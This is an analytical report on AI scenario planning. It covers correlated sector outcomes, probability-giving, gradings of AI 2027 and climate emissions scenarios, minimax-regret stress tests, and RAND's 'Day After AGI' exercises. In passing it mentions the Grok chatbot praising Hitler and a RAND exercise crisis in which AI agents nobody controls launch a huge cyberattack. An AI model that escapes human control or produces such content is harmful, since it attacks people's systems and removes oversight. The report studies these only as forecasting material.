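Sectors share suppliers and laws, so their outcomes are probably correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fast or slow, and AI transforms each of ten sectors independently with a probability of 90% in a fast world and 10% in a slow one. Each sector has a 50% chance overall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), but all ten end up alike about 35% of the time, compared with 0.2% if their outcomes were uncorrelated.

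| Outcome across ten sectors | Independent | Fast or slow world |
|---|---|---|
| All ten alike | 0.2% | 35% |
| One differs from the other nine | 2% | 39% |
| At least two sectors on each side | 98% | 26% |

In the fast-or-slow case, uniform outcomes are common enough that every scenario set should include them, but at least one sector differs from the rest about two times in three. The most common result is a single exception, such as hospitals in a fast world. Any particular exception is much less likely. The chance that AI transforms every sector except hospitals is 1.9%, while the chance that it transforms all ten sectors is 17%.

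These results are sensitive to the strength of the correlation. If the chances are 70% in a fast world and 30% in a slow one, all ten sectors end up alike only 3% of the time. Questions about single sectors can't show how strong the correlation is, so the planner has to ask about pairs, such as how likely AI is to transform insurance if it transforms software. An expert who thinks the sectors are independent should answer 50%. The 70-and-30 case implies 58% and the 90-and-10 case 82%. From the answers to a few questions like this, the planner could tell whether mixed futures deserve most of the attention or about a quarter of it.

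### Whether to give probabilities at all

Many scenario writers refuse to give probabilities. GO-Science gives none for its five AI scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues give none for their three. The philosophical argument for refusing is that probabilities require a complete list of what could happen. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that such a list is possible only in a closed system, and that economies and societies are mostly open, so causes nobody has listed keep appearing. They accept that short-term forecasting is easier, because less can change.

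According to *Scenario-based Kaya identity analysis for city-level carbon dioxide emissions*, opponents also object that probabilities make people concentrate on the likeliest scenario, spoil the story and cause arguments within the team. Assigning a probability to every outcome does not necessarily make people more careful either. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, asking for the likelihood of every possible outcome usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

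The main reply is that readers will supply their own probabilities if the writers don't. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued this in a 2001 article, quoted by Morgan, about the IPCC's emissions scenarios, whose writers expressed "no preference" among them. He said policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the effects were, and would have to work out their own if none were given. An official who reads GO-Science's five unranked AI scenarios may treat each as 20% likely, or may ignore Take-Off because it sounds like fiction. GO-Science supports neither reading, but can't prevent them.

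Morgan's answer is to put probabilities on broad regions of possible futures rather than on single storylines, because the probability of any exact storyline is practically zero. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan compares these regions to the cones on hurricane maps, which show where a storm may go. An AI planner could likewise put a probability on "at least two of the ten sectors on each side" and use the story of a hospital in March 2030 to illustrate that outcome, without giving the story its own probability.

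A planner can also leave some probability for "none of these", to cover futures that nobody has thought of. This keeps the probabilities of the listed futures from adding up to 100%, though, as Derbyshire and colleagues point out, it does nothing to prevent surprises.

Forecasters can also avoid choosing between whole scenarios by asking conditional questions, such as how likely hospitals are to let AI act without a doctor's approval if the law changes by 2028. Someone who thinks nobody can forecast the law may still have a useful view of how hospitals would respond. RAND and Metaculus's proposal to turn scenarios into forecasting questions could include conditional ones.

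There is a little evidence that long-range probability forecasts can be informative. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but did no better on changes to national borders. The study was small, and its questions concerned things that seldom change. AI adoption changes much faster, so a four-year forecast to 2030 may be closer in difficulty to those 25-year forecasts than its length suggests.

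On balance, the case for giving probabilities to broad classes of scenarios and to conditional questions is stronger than the case for giving none. The evidence on detail and splitting is a good reason not to assign probabilities to individual scenarios.

### How to score each approach

Forecasters can score probabilities on classes like any other forecast. Suppose one team thinks the ten sectors are independent, another believes in the fast-or-slow world, and each uses the matching column of percentages for the three classes. If all but one of the sectors have the same outcome, the independent team's Brier score is 1.92 and the other team's is 0.56. If the sectors split five to five, the independent team scores almost 0 and the other team 0.82.

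The outcomes at a single date can be strong evidence about which team is right. Ten identical outcomes are about 180 times as likely in the fast-or-slow world as under independence, while an even split is about 165 times as likely under independence. Seven transformed sectors and three untransformed would favour independence by only four to one. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on bets like this in advance, so that neither side can reinterpret its forecast afterwards.

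A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the law on diagnosis doesn't change by 2028, for example, nobody can score a forecast of what hospitals would do if it changed. Planners can also ask what hospitals will do if the law stays the same, so that they can always score one of the two forecasts.

Planners can also check forecasts for consistency before 2030. If the chance of a major AI accident is 10% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A forecaster who says 40% has added up the yearly chances, and one who says 10% has given the chance for a single year. A forecaster's probabilities for single sectors should also be consistent with their probabilities for pairs of sectors.

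Scenarios without probabilities have to be judged another way, such as by how close the nearest one came to what happened. GO-Science's scores for its scenarios on six axes make this possible. Suppose the UK ends 2030 with scores of 3 each for capability, access and security, and 2 each for adoption, labour displacement and cooperation. The differences across the six axes add up to 6 points for Slow Burn, the nearest scenario, and 7 each for Open Frontier and Augmented Growth.

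A distance of 6 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a large enough set will always contain something close. A fair test would measure the same distance for many random sets of five combinations and count how often they came closer. For scenarios in which sectors differ, the scorer would have to compare outcomes sector by sector, because a single adoption score can't distinguish uneven adoption from even adoption.

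## How past scenarios compared with what happened

Climate researchers have published emissions scenarios since 1990, which gives them the longest record that anyone can check against events. The record for AI scenarios is much shorter, but AI 2027 contains enough dates and figures for others to grade it. In both fields, the scenarios matched events better overall than they did for particular regions, industries or institutions.

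### Four generations of emissions scenarios

IPCC reports have used four generations of emissions scenarios, published in 1990, 1992, 2000 and the 2010s. The newest generation includes the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared all four with actual global emissions after 1990. It first sorted the scenarios into five families, because each generation had its own names and storylines.

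| Family | Typical storyline | Emissions in 2100, in billion tonnes of carbon (1990: about 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Global sustainability | Governments cooperate and put sustainable development before growth | 3–7 |
| Regional sustainability | Moderate innovation in rich regions, slow growth in emissions | 10–14 |
| Middle of the road | Past trends broadly continue | About 20 |
| Regional competition | Weak economies, high population, little environmental regulation | 22–28 |
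| Rapid growth | Fast economic growth, mostly on fossil fuels | 30–35 |

A few scenarios have emissions that don't fit their family. For example, in two of the rapid-growth scenarios from 2000, the world moves away from fossil fuels and emissions peak this century.

Pedersen and colleagues checked five measures: carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, population, GDP, total energy and fossil energy. Because the scenarios started from slightly different values and gave results only every 5, 10 or 25 years, the researchers compared average yearly growth between the first and last dates rather than levels.

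Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2018, or about 60% in total. This was near the middle of the range in the three later generations of scenarios, but after 2000 emissions rose above the top of the range in the 1990 scenarios. The later scenarios were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of growth from 1900 to 1990, which was about 2.8% a year and would have more than doubled emissions by 2018.

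The scenarios were less accurate about energy sources. In the 1992 set, non-fossil energy grew by 2.8% to 4.9% a year, but the actual rate was 1.7%, no higher than for fossil energy. Most of the scenarios also overestimated nuclear power.

### Different storylines in different regions

The scenarios were closer to the actual world total than to the actual results for groups of countries. The generations of scenarios defined the OECD differently, with 24 countries in 1992 and 44 in the newest set, so Pedersen and colleagues recalculated the historical figures for each definition.

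| | Growth in emissions compared with the scenarios | Nearest storylines |
|---|---|---|
| World | Near the middle of the three later sets | Middle of the road, global sustainability |
| OECD countries | At the bottom of the 1992 range and below the two later ones | Global and regional sustainability |
| All other countries | Above the 1992 and 2000 ranges, near the top of the newest one | Rapid growth, regional competition |

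The errors for the two groups largely cancelled out in the world total. In an invented example, two regions start with equal emissions, and a scenario has both regions' emissions growing by 1.7% a year for 28 years. If one region's emissions stay flat and the other's grow by 2.9% a year, the scenario gets the total right but both regions wrong.

Pedersen and colleagues describe the past three decades as "a combination of contrasting storylines in different areas at different times". This is good evidence that no single storyline fits every region, but weaker evidence that each region followed its own storyline.

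A region can match a scenario's numbers without matching its storyline. Countries outside the OECD were close to both the rapid-growth and the regional-competition families, which describe opposite economies. In the rapid-growth family, poor countries catch up quickly, while in the regional-competition family, growth is weak and technology improves slowly, which poorly fits China since 1990. The GDP figures might have settled which storyline fits better, but the paper's results section reports that growth outside the OECD fell short of the newest scenarios, and its conclusion reports that growth exceeded them.

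Trade also complicates the comparison, because the scenarios count emissions in the country that makes a product rather than the one that buys it. Counting by consumption instead added 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the United States and 1.4 tonnes in the EU. Some of the OECD's apparent sustainability therefore reflected rapid growth in the countries that supplied it, though Pedersen and colleagues could not work out how much. Similarly, in an AI scenario, a hospital that sends its billing to a company run largely by AI could look like a slow adopter, because the AI use would be recorded under the other company.

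The figures for the two groups are also averages. The non-OECD group contains China, India and many of the world's poorest countries, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend using smaller regions in future.

### The dispute over high and low scenarios

Researchers had checked the scenarios several times before, and their criticisms changed over time. In 2003, Castles and Henderson argued that the 2000 set exaggerated growth in poor countries, and therefore emissions, because its writers converted incomes at market exchange rates instead of adjusting for purchasing power. Later research found that the conversion method made little difference to projected emissions. Van Vuuren and O'Neill made the first numerical comparison in 2006, using data for the 1990s.

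By 2007 critics were saying the scenarios were too low rather than too high. Raupach and colleagues pointed out that emissions were growing faster than in most of the fossil-heavy scenarios, and in 2013 Peters and colleagues asked whether the top of the newest range was too low. But yearly growth had just slowed to less than 1%. It stayed below 1% until 2016, and emissions returned to the middle of the range.

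Those critics were measuring during an unusual period. Pedersen and colleagues found that emissions were close to the middle-of-the-road and sustainability scenario families from 1992 to 1998, between middle-of-the-road and regional competition until 2012, and then close to the first two again. Someone who checked the scenarios in 2010 would have concluded that they were too low, and someone who looked only at 2013 to 2016 might have found them too high, but neither would have learned much about 2100.

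The very high scenarios are also hard to judge because the IPCC asked for its 1992 and 2000 sets to leave out climate policy. Scenarios that were right about a world without climate policy will still look too high if governments cut emissions. They mislead people who take them as the expected future, but Pedersen and colleagues think they are still useful as a baseline to show what policy has changed.

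GO-Science's 2023 AI scenarios will also be hard to check against what happens, because they assume that the UK government introduces no new policies. If the government changes the rules on medical AI in 2028 and hospitals in 2030 don't match the scenarios, the difference won't show whether the experts misjudged hospitals or the government acted on their warning.

### The first grading of AI 2027

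*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to grade because its stated goal was predictive accuracy. It follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research until AI becomes superhuman in 2027.

*AI 2027* took 2027 as the single most likely year for the events it describes, but the team's median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress would be slower in about four futures out of five. The team therefore expected events to move more slowly than in the story.

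*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) assesses the scenario's claims about 2025. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For instance, the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach a $500 billion valuation about two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI took about six months, so its pace on that measure was roughly a third.

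| Item | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |
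| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than one from early 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Already under way in early 2025 | Behind |

The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was either on schedule or well behind, depending on the comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical AI 2027 trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

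The speed-up of research was behind the pace forecast in AI 2027 because the starting estimate changed. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. By the new estimate, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as the group had originally thought it was at the start. In a reply to a reader, the group called the resulting grade arguably too harsh (AI Futures Project, 2026).

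Overall, events moved at about 65% of the story's pace. At that speed, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The group didn't want that subject to dominate, so it also averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%.

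Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. As predicted, AI assistants that could order food or book travel struggled to find users, while programmers quickly adopted coding agents. The writers had also expected no more unprompted chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They listed the "MechaHitler" episode, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as only a possible counterexample, partly because users had encouraged it.

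### What one overall pace leaves out

A single pace for the whole scenario implies that its events happen in the same order, only later. By the spring of 2026 the order had changed. An independent observer tracking 53 predictions from AI 2027 had graded 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. The other 22 were only starting to show or couldn't be tested yet. Several measures of AI ability were behind the scenario's schedule, but some of the dangers had come early. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which the scenario places in early 2027.

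AI improved faster at hacking than the story expected, and more slowly on a well-known coding test. Finding software flaws is itself a capability, so "risks before capabilities" doesn't quite describe this. Other forecasters made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for very hard mathematics problems was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. On Cybench, a hacking test, respondents expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 88%, and the AI Futures Project puts the real figure at 81%.

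A government that planned around the scenario at 75% of its original speed would have been badly prepared for AI that could find software flaws in bulk. At that speed, an event from early 2027 moves to about August 2027, more than a year after this AI arrived.

The delay in security made the mismatch worse. By the middle of 2026 in the story, the leading developer can protect itself against criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. In its August 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached that standard. At the slower pace, that milestone is due only around the end of 2026, so it may still be met roughly on time. But in 2026 real hacking ability matched the story's 2027 level while security was below its 2026 level, a combination that no single pace would have produced.

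### Gradings from the second half of 2026

The August grading put the overall pace higher, at 70% to 90%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as one of four methods for forecasting when AI would automate coding. The new figure isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the group had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 tests and late-2025 computing power.

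The story was least accurate about politics. The largest error was about public opinion. In the survey the group had chosen, the importance people gave to AI had not risen at all. The story also has China's leadership "wake up" in mid-2026, merge the country's AI projects and give them priority for computing power, but the group saw no sign of this. The story was nearly right about Chinese technology. It put the best Chinese models six months behind the American leader, and the measured gap was about seven months.

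In replies to readers of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group conceded that public opinion perhaps shouldn't have counted towards the pace, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out makes sense for predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability. But public opinion may be the most useful part of the grading for a health ministry, which needs to know whether patients will object to AI in hospitals.

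AI 2027 underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd still found AI 2027 to be one of the most accurate of the forecasts he compared. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI most. At the end of 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so people could underestimate AI in mathematics and still be accurate about its effect on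 the economy.

The speed-up of research was one of the slowest items in February but became the fastest in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is five months ahead of AI 2027.

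The speed-up surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had given it less than a 4% chance. In August, Lifland's median date for automated coding was January 2030. By November, he and his colleagues all expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027.

Data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, suggest something quite different. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures they had published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam also calculated from METR's tests that the best model in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks, 133 times OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI's agents were therefore reliable only on tasks that take a person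 about 12 minutes.

Both findings could be true, because METR's tests use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, while work inside a company is messier. Naam discusses the objection that no AI could reach an 80% success rate if more than a fifth of the tasks staff hand over are impossible as described. He also complains that Anthropic made METR black out the strongest evidence in its report, so outsiders can't check how far ahead the company is. If Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, a scenario may need more than one row for "AI developers".

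Tadepalli's more basic objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate that research, but think further gains will depend on collecting data in other fields, which takes time. If they are right, AI developers could be months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario while hospitals and law firms are years behind it.

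### "What 2026 Looks Like" and "Situational Awareness"

People took AI 2027 seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier success at forecasting. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which described AI progress year by year from 2022. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right, and listed three errors. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come.

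Two of those events happened early and one didn't happen. As with AI 2027, the social effect lagged behind the technology. Alexander's verdict calls for some caution, because he gave it while announcing a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo. He also gave it too soon to cover the last part of the forecast, from mid-2025 to the end of 2026.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that AI as capable as people at most mental work was plausible by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades the essay's eight main predictions: three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are undecided and two are too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available AI models would fall far behind the best private ones.

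That mistake matters more than one wrong prediction in eight suggests, because some of the predictions depend on others. Much of the essay is about how the United States could keep a decisive lead over China by guarding its laboratories' secrets. If anyone can download a model only months behind the best, guarding those secrets protects a smaller lead.

### How much a grading can prove

The people who wrote a scenario often grade it too, because they know best what they meant. Two of the seven people who checked the emissions scenarios, van Vuuren and Swart, had helped to write some of them. The AI Futures Project chose the weights, dropped some predictions and decided what counted as a match. It doesn't seem to have made these choices to improve its own results. In February it preferred the averages by category, which gave a slower pace than the averages of individual predictions, and in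 August it called public opinion its biggest error. But readers can't tell how much the result would change if someone else made the choices. The *Situational awareness* scorecard lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which is a good remedy.

Vague and easy predictions raise a scenario's share of correct predictions. AI 2027's description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out, as the graders acknowledged. They also wrote that companies now update their models frequently, as predicted, but a reader objected that the scenario had never defined "frequently". If a tracker gives such claims the same weight as a revenue forecast for a specific date, the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of foresight. Todd's comparison is more informative because other forecasters were predicting some of the same numbers,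 and beating them is difficult.

The date of grading also matters, in AI as in emissions. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, shows that three of AI 2027's writers moved their dates for superhuman coding back during 2025. This brought them closer to the view of the company, which had been more sceptical from the start. In early 2026, two of them moved their dates earlier again. The February grading came near the end of the slower spell and the November grading came in a faster spell, so neither is a good guide to the long-run pace.

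Scenarios that were not meant as predictions can reasonably be tested by whether events stayed inside their range, as emissions did for three generations of IPCC scenarios out of four. It would be unfair to count four of five scenarios as failures because only one resembles what happened, since the IPCC's writers were exploring what might happen and many scenario writers refuse to give probabilities at all. But the actual world total can fall inside its range even when the figures for both groups of countries fall outside theirs, so a set of AI scenarios should be tested separately for each sector.

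Scenarios can be graded only if someone collects the figures. Revenue was easy to grade because companies and journalists report it. Graders had to guess how much AI speeds up research, and within a year their guesses moved from far behind schedule to well ahead of it. Few statistics show how much freedom hospitals or councils give AI, so a planner who wants to grade predictions about this in 2030 would have to start measuring it now.

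## Testing decisions against mixed futures

Scenarios are useful mainly for improving decisions, which they can do even if they turn out wrong. Planners usually connect scenarios to decisions with a stress test, in which they assume that each scenario in turn comes true and estimate how well a plan would work. The aim is to find futures in which the plan would fail badly while there is still time to change it. If each scenario assumes the same outcome in every sector, the test can't identify plans that succeed or fail only when outcomes differ between sectors.

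### Stress tests and regret

Suppose a government has one budget for dealing with AI's effect on jobs. It can do nothing, pay for retraining, or give cash support to people who lose their jobs. The table shows an invented score, or payoff, for each option in three futures, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Option | Slow everywhere | Fast everywhere | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 2 |
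| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Cash support | 6 | 7 | 2 |

If AI spreads slowly everywhere, few people lose their jobs and any support programme mostly wastes money. If it spreads quickly everywhere, retraining achieves almost nothing because no sector is hiring, while cash payments at least cover people's rent. In the mixed future, retraining works very well because some sectors shed workers while others need them. Cash payments help people for a while but don't move them into the sectors that are hiring, so the benefits only cover the cost.

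No option is best in all three futures. A planner can use the minimax regret rule to choose an option without assigning probabilities to the futures. An option's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the option's own payoff. In the fast future, for example, the best payoff is 7 and retraining's payoff is 1, so retraining has a regret of 6. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the three futures and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

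| Option | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if mixed | Largest, two uniform futures | Largest, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Retraining | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cash support | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The rule picks cash support when only the two uniform futures are considered, but retraining when the mixed future is added. This change could not be predicted from the uniform futures alone, where retraining averages 4.5 and cash support averages 6.5.

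The result depends on estimated payoffs. If cash support scored 4 in the mixed future instead of 2, its largest regret would be 5 and the rule would pick it again. The government could perhaps raise the score this much by paying only people from the shrinking sectors. If retraining scored 0 in the fast future instead of 1, all three options would tie with a largest regret of 7. A planner should change each payoff by a point or two, and treat the options as roughly equal if the choice keeps changing.

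Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose an official proposes an emergency income for every adult, which scores 0 in the slow future, 10 in the fast one and 0 in the mixed one. Its largest regret is 10, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best payoff in the fast future from 7 to 10, so retraining's regret there rises from 6 to 9. The rule then picks cash support again, because its largest regret is still 7. Many people find this hard to accept, because the government's real choice hasn't changed.

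The rule also ignores how likely each future is, so it would pick retraining even if the mixed future had a 1% chance. A planner with rough probabilities can compare average payoffs instead. If the two uniform futures are equally likely, retraining has a higher average payoff than cash support once the chance of the mixed future passes about 22%. In the earlier fast-or-slow example, at least two of the ten sectors were fast and at least two were slow 26% of the time. That is just over the threshold, so a fairly small change in how closely sectors move together could reverse the choice.

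Governments can often fund more than one option. If half the money buys half the benefit, splitting the budget equally between retraining and cash support scores 7, 4 and 5.5 in the three futures. The largest regret is then 3.5, well below that of any single option. Some programmes can't be split like this. For example, a half-sized retraining scheme may still need all its colleges and managers.

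### Whether scenarios change decisions

The best direct evidence comes from three field experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, in which experts on US freight transport judged real investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. Before each workshop, the experts said which investments the host agency should make over the next 30 years and, for the first two workshops, how confident they were. At the workshop, each group stress-tested the investments against one scenario. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. The groups then compared results, looking for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. Finally, the experts answered the original questions again.

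At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed, and at an ocean port, 70% of 285 did. These figures count both switches between yes and no and changes in confidence alone. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the transport department's had four, which may explain part of the difference, because a finer scale picks up smaller changes.

Average confidence hardly changed in the port workshop, from 0.811 before it to 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 means certain. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that experts in the state workshop gave the top level of confidence to 158 judgements beforehand and 157 afterwards, but 51 judgements had dropped from that level and 50 others had risen to it. Averages across sectors often hide opposing changes in the same way.

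Experts' views tended to move towards whatever suited the scenario they had read. At the port, 63% of changed judgements about investments that were useful in the expert's scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For wasteful investments, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Part of this match results from the method, because votes from the same groups decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful. In both workshops, experts changed about 36% of the judgements they had been surest of, compared with roughly three-quarters of the rest.

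In the third workshop, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible approach, paying for specific projects straight away, fell from 65% to 50%. The share for giving money to regions without naming the projects rose from 12% to 23%. Flexible funding suits mixed futures because a government can send it to whichever sector turns out to need it, though it isn't always the best choice for present conditions.

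None of the workshops had a control group, because the host agencies wanted everyone's advice. So nobody knows how many judgements would have changed if the experts had discussed freight for a day without scenarios, or had answered the questions twice. The participants also weren't accountable for their recommendations. The direction of the changes is harder to explain by chance than their number. It suggests that people who read only uniform scenarios will favour policies that suit uniform futures and that, in the example, retraining would have few supporters until somebody read the mixed scenario.

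Other studies are smaller or less direct. Phadnis and colleagues summarise an experiment by Meissner and Wulf (2013) in which students who used scenarios showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. These students also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, tested the common claim that scenarios help organisations respond quickly to change. They ran projects lasting about four months in four organisations and surveyed 42 participants at the start and end. Average scores on the four parts of the survey moved by 0.11 points or less on a scale from 0 to 6, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This study also had no comparison group, and it fell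 slightly short of its planned 45 participants. The researchers did the final survey at the end of the last workshop, before participants could have used what they had learned. The result doesn't contradict the freight experiments, because someone can prefer a more flexible investment without thinking their employer has become more agile.

The broadest review is the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which a RAND team prepared. It covers 52 studies and finds "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that supporters often claim. Only one of the 52 measured organisational performance, and it found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the higher profits could be the cause rather than the result, since successful firms can more easily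 afford scenario planning.

The success stories have a similar weakness. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi describe a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which Enron couldn't support its growth, reduced their dependence on it, and survived Enron's bankruptcy in 2001. People remember this case because Enron collapsed, and nobody tells the story of a firm that spent money preparing for the failure of a sponsor that is still in business.

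The agency found that managers may reject a scenario that describes a threat they can do nothing about. A hospital manager might dismiss a scenario of fast change everywhere for this reason but take a mixed future seriously, because some sectors in it could still help. The review also cites an argument that methods based on two axes tend to exclude surprising or paradoxical combinations as inconsistent. Such methods could easily exclude a future in which AI is very capable but hospitals barely use it.

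Scenarios probably change what people recommend, and their content affects the direction of the change. The evidence that the new recommendations are better is much weaker.

### Planning for demanding futures

RAND's recent advice on artificial general intelligence (AGI) focuses more on preparing for several futures than on choosing between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It recommends planning for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are hard to cope with, especially those that governments haven't prepared for. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan in this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

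Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether any policy would change that chance. In the jobs example, it would be more useful to forecast how many redundant accountants would find work within a year if the retraining budget doubled, and how many if it stayed the same.

Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. It brings together existing work and doesn't test whether its advice improves decisions.

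One of its arguments is that tools built for a demanding future often work well in easier ones. This is plausible for tools such as emergency communications, which are useful in small crises as well as large ones, but it fails in the jobs example. Fast change everywhere is the hardest future for workers, and cash support is the best response to it, but in the mixed future cash does no better than doing nothing. The argument works when futures differ mainly in severity, but when they differ in which sectors are hiring, the most demanding future may need a different tool from the others.

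RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. They receive reports of an AI crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response, then do the same again after the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

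| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | What the players' advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then a US company says it already has AGI | How much time there was to act, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A huge cyberattack, which turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls | Who the players thought was responsible |
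| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic | Whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers |

The first and last rows come from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds.

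RAND used a different crisis in each exercise. When it repeated an exercise, it changed the players and made only small changes to the text. It did not vary how much AI different sectors were using. Players assumed that, apart from the crisis, the world would be much as it is today, so AI adoption was uneven in the same way in every run. The four runs of Robot Insurgency can therefore show whether different people react differently to the same attack, but not whether the best response changes if hospitals depend heavily on AI and water companies don't.

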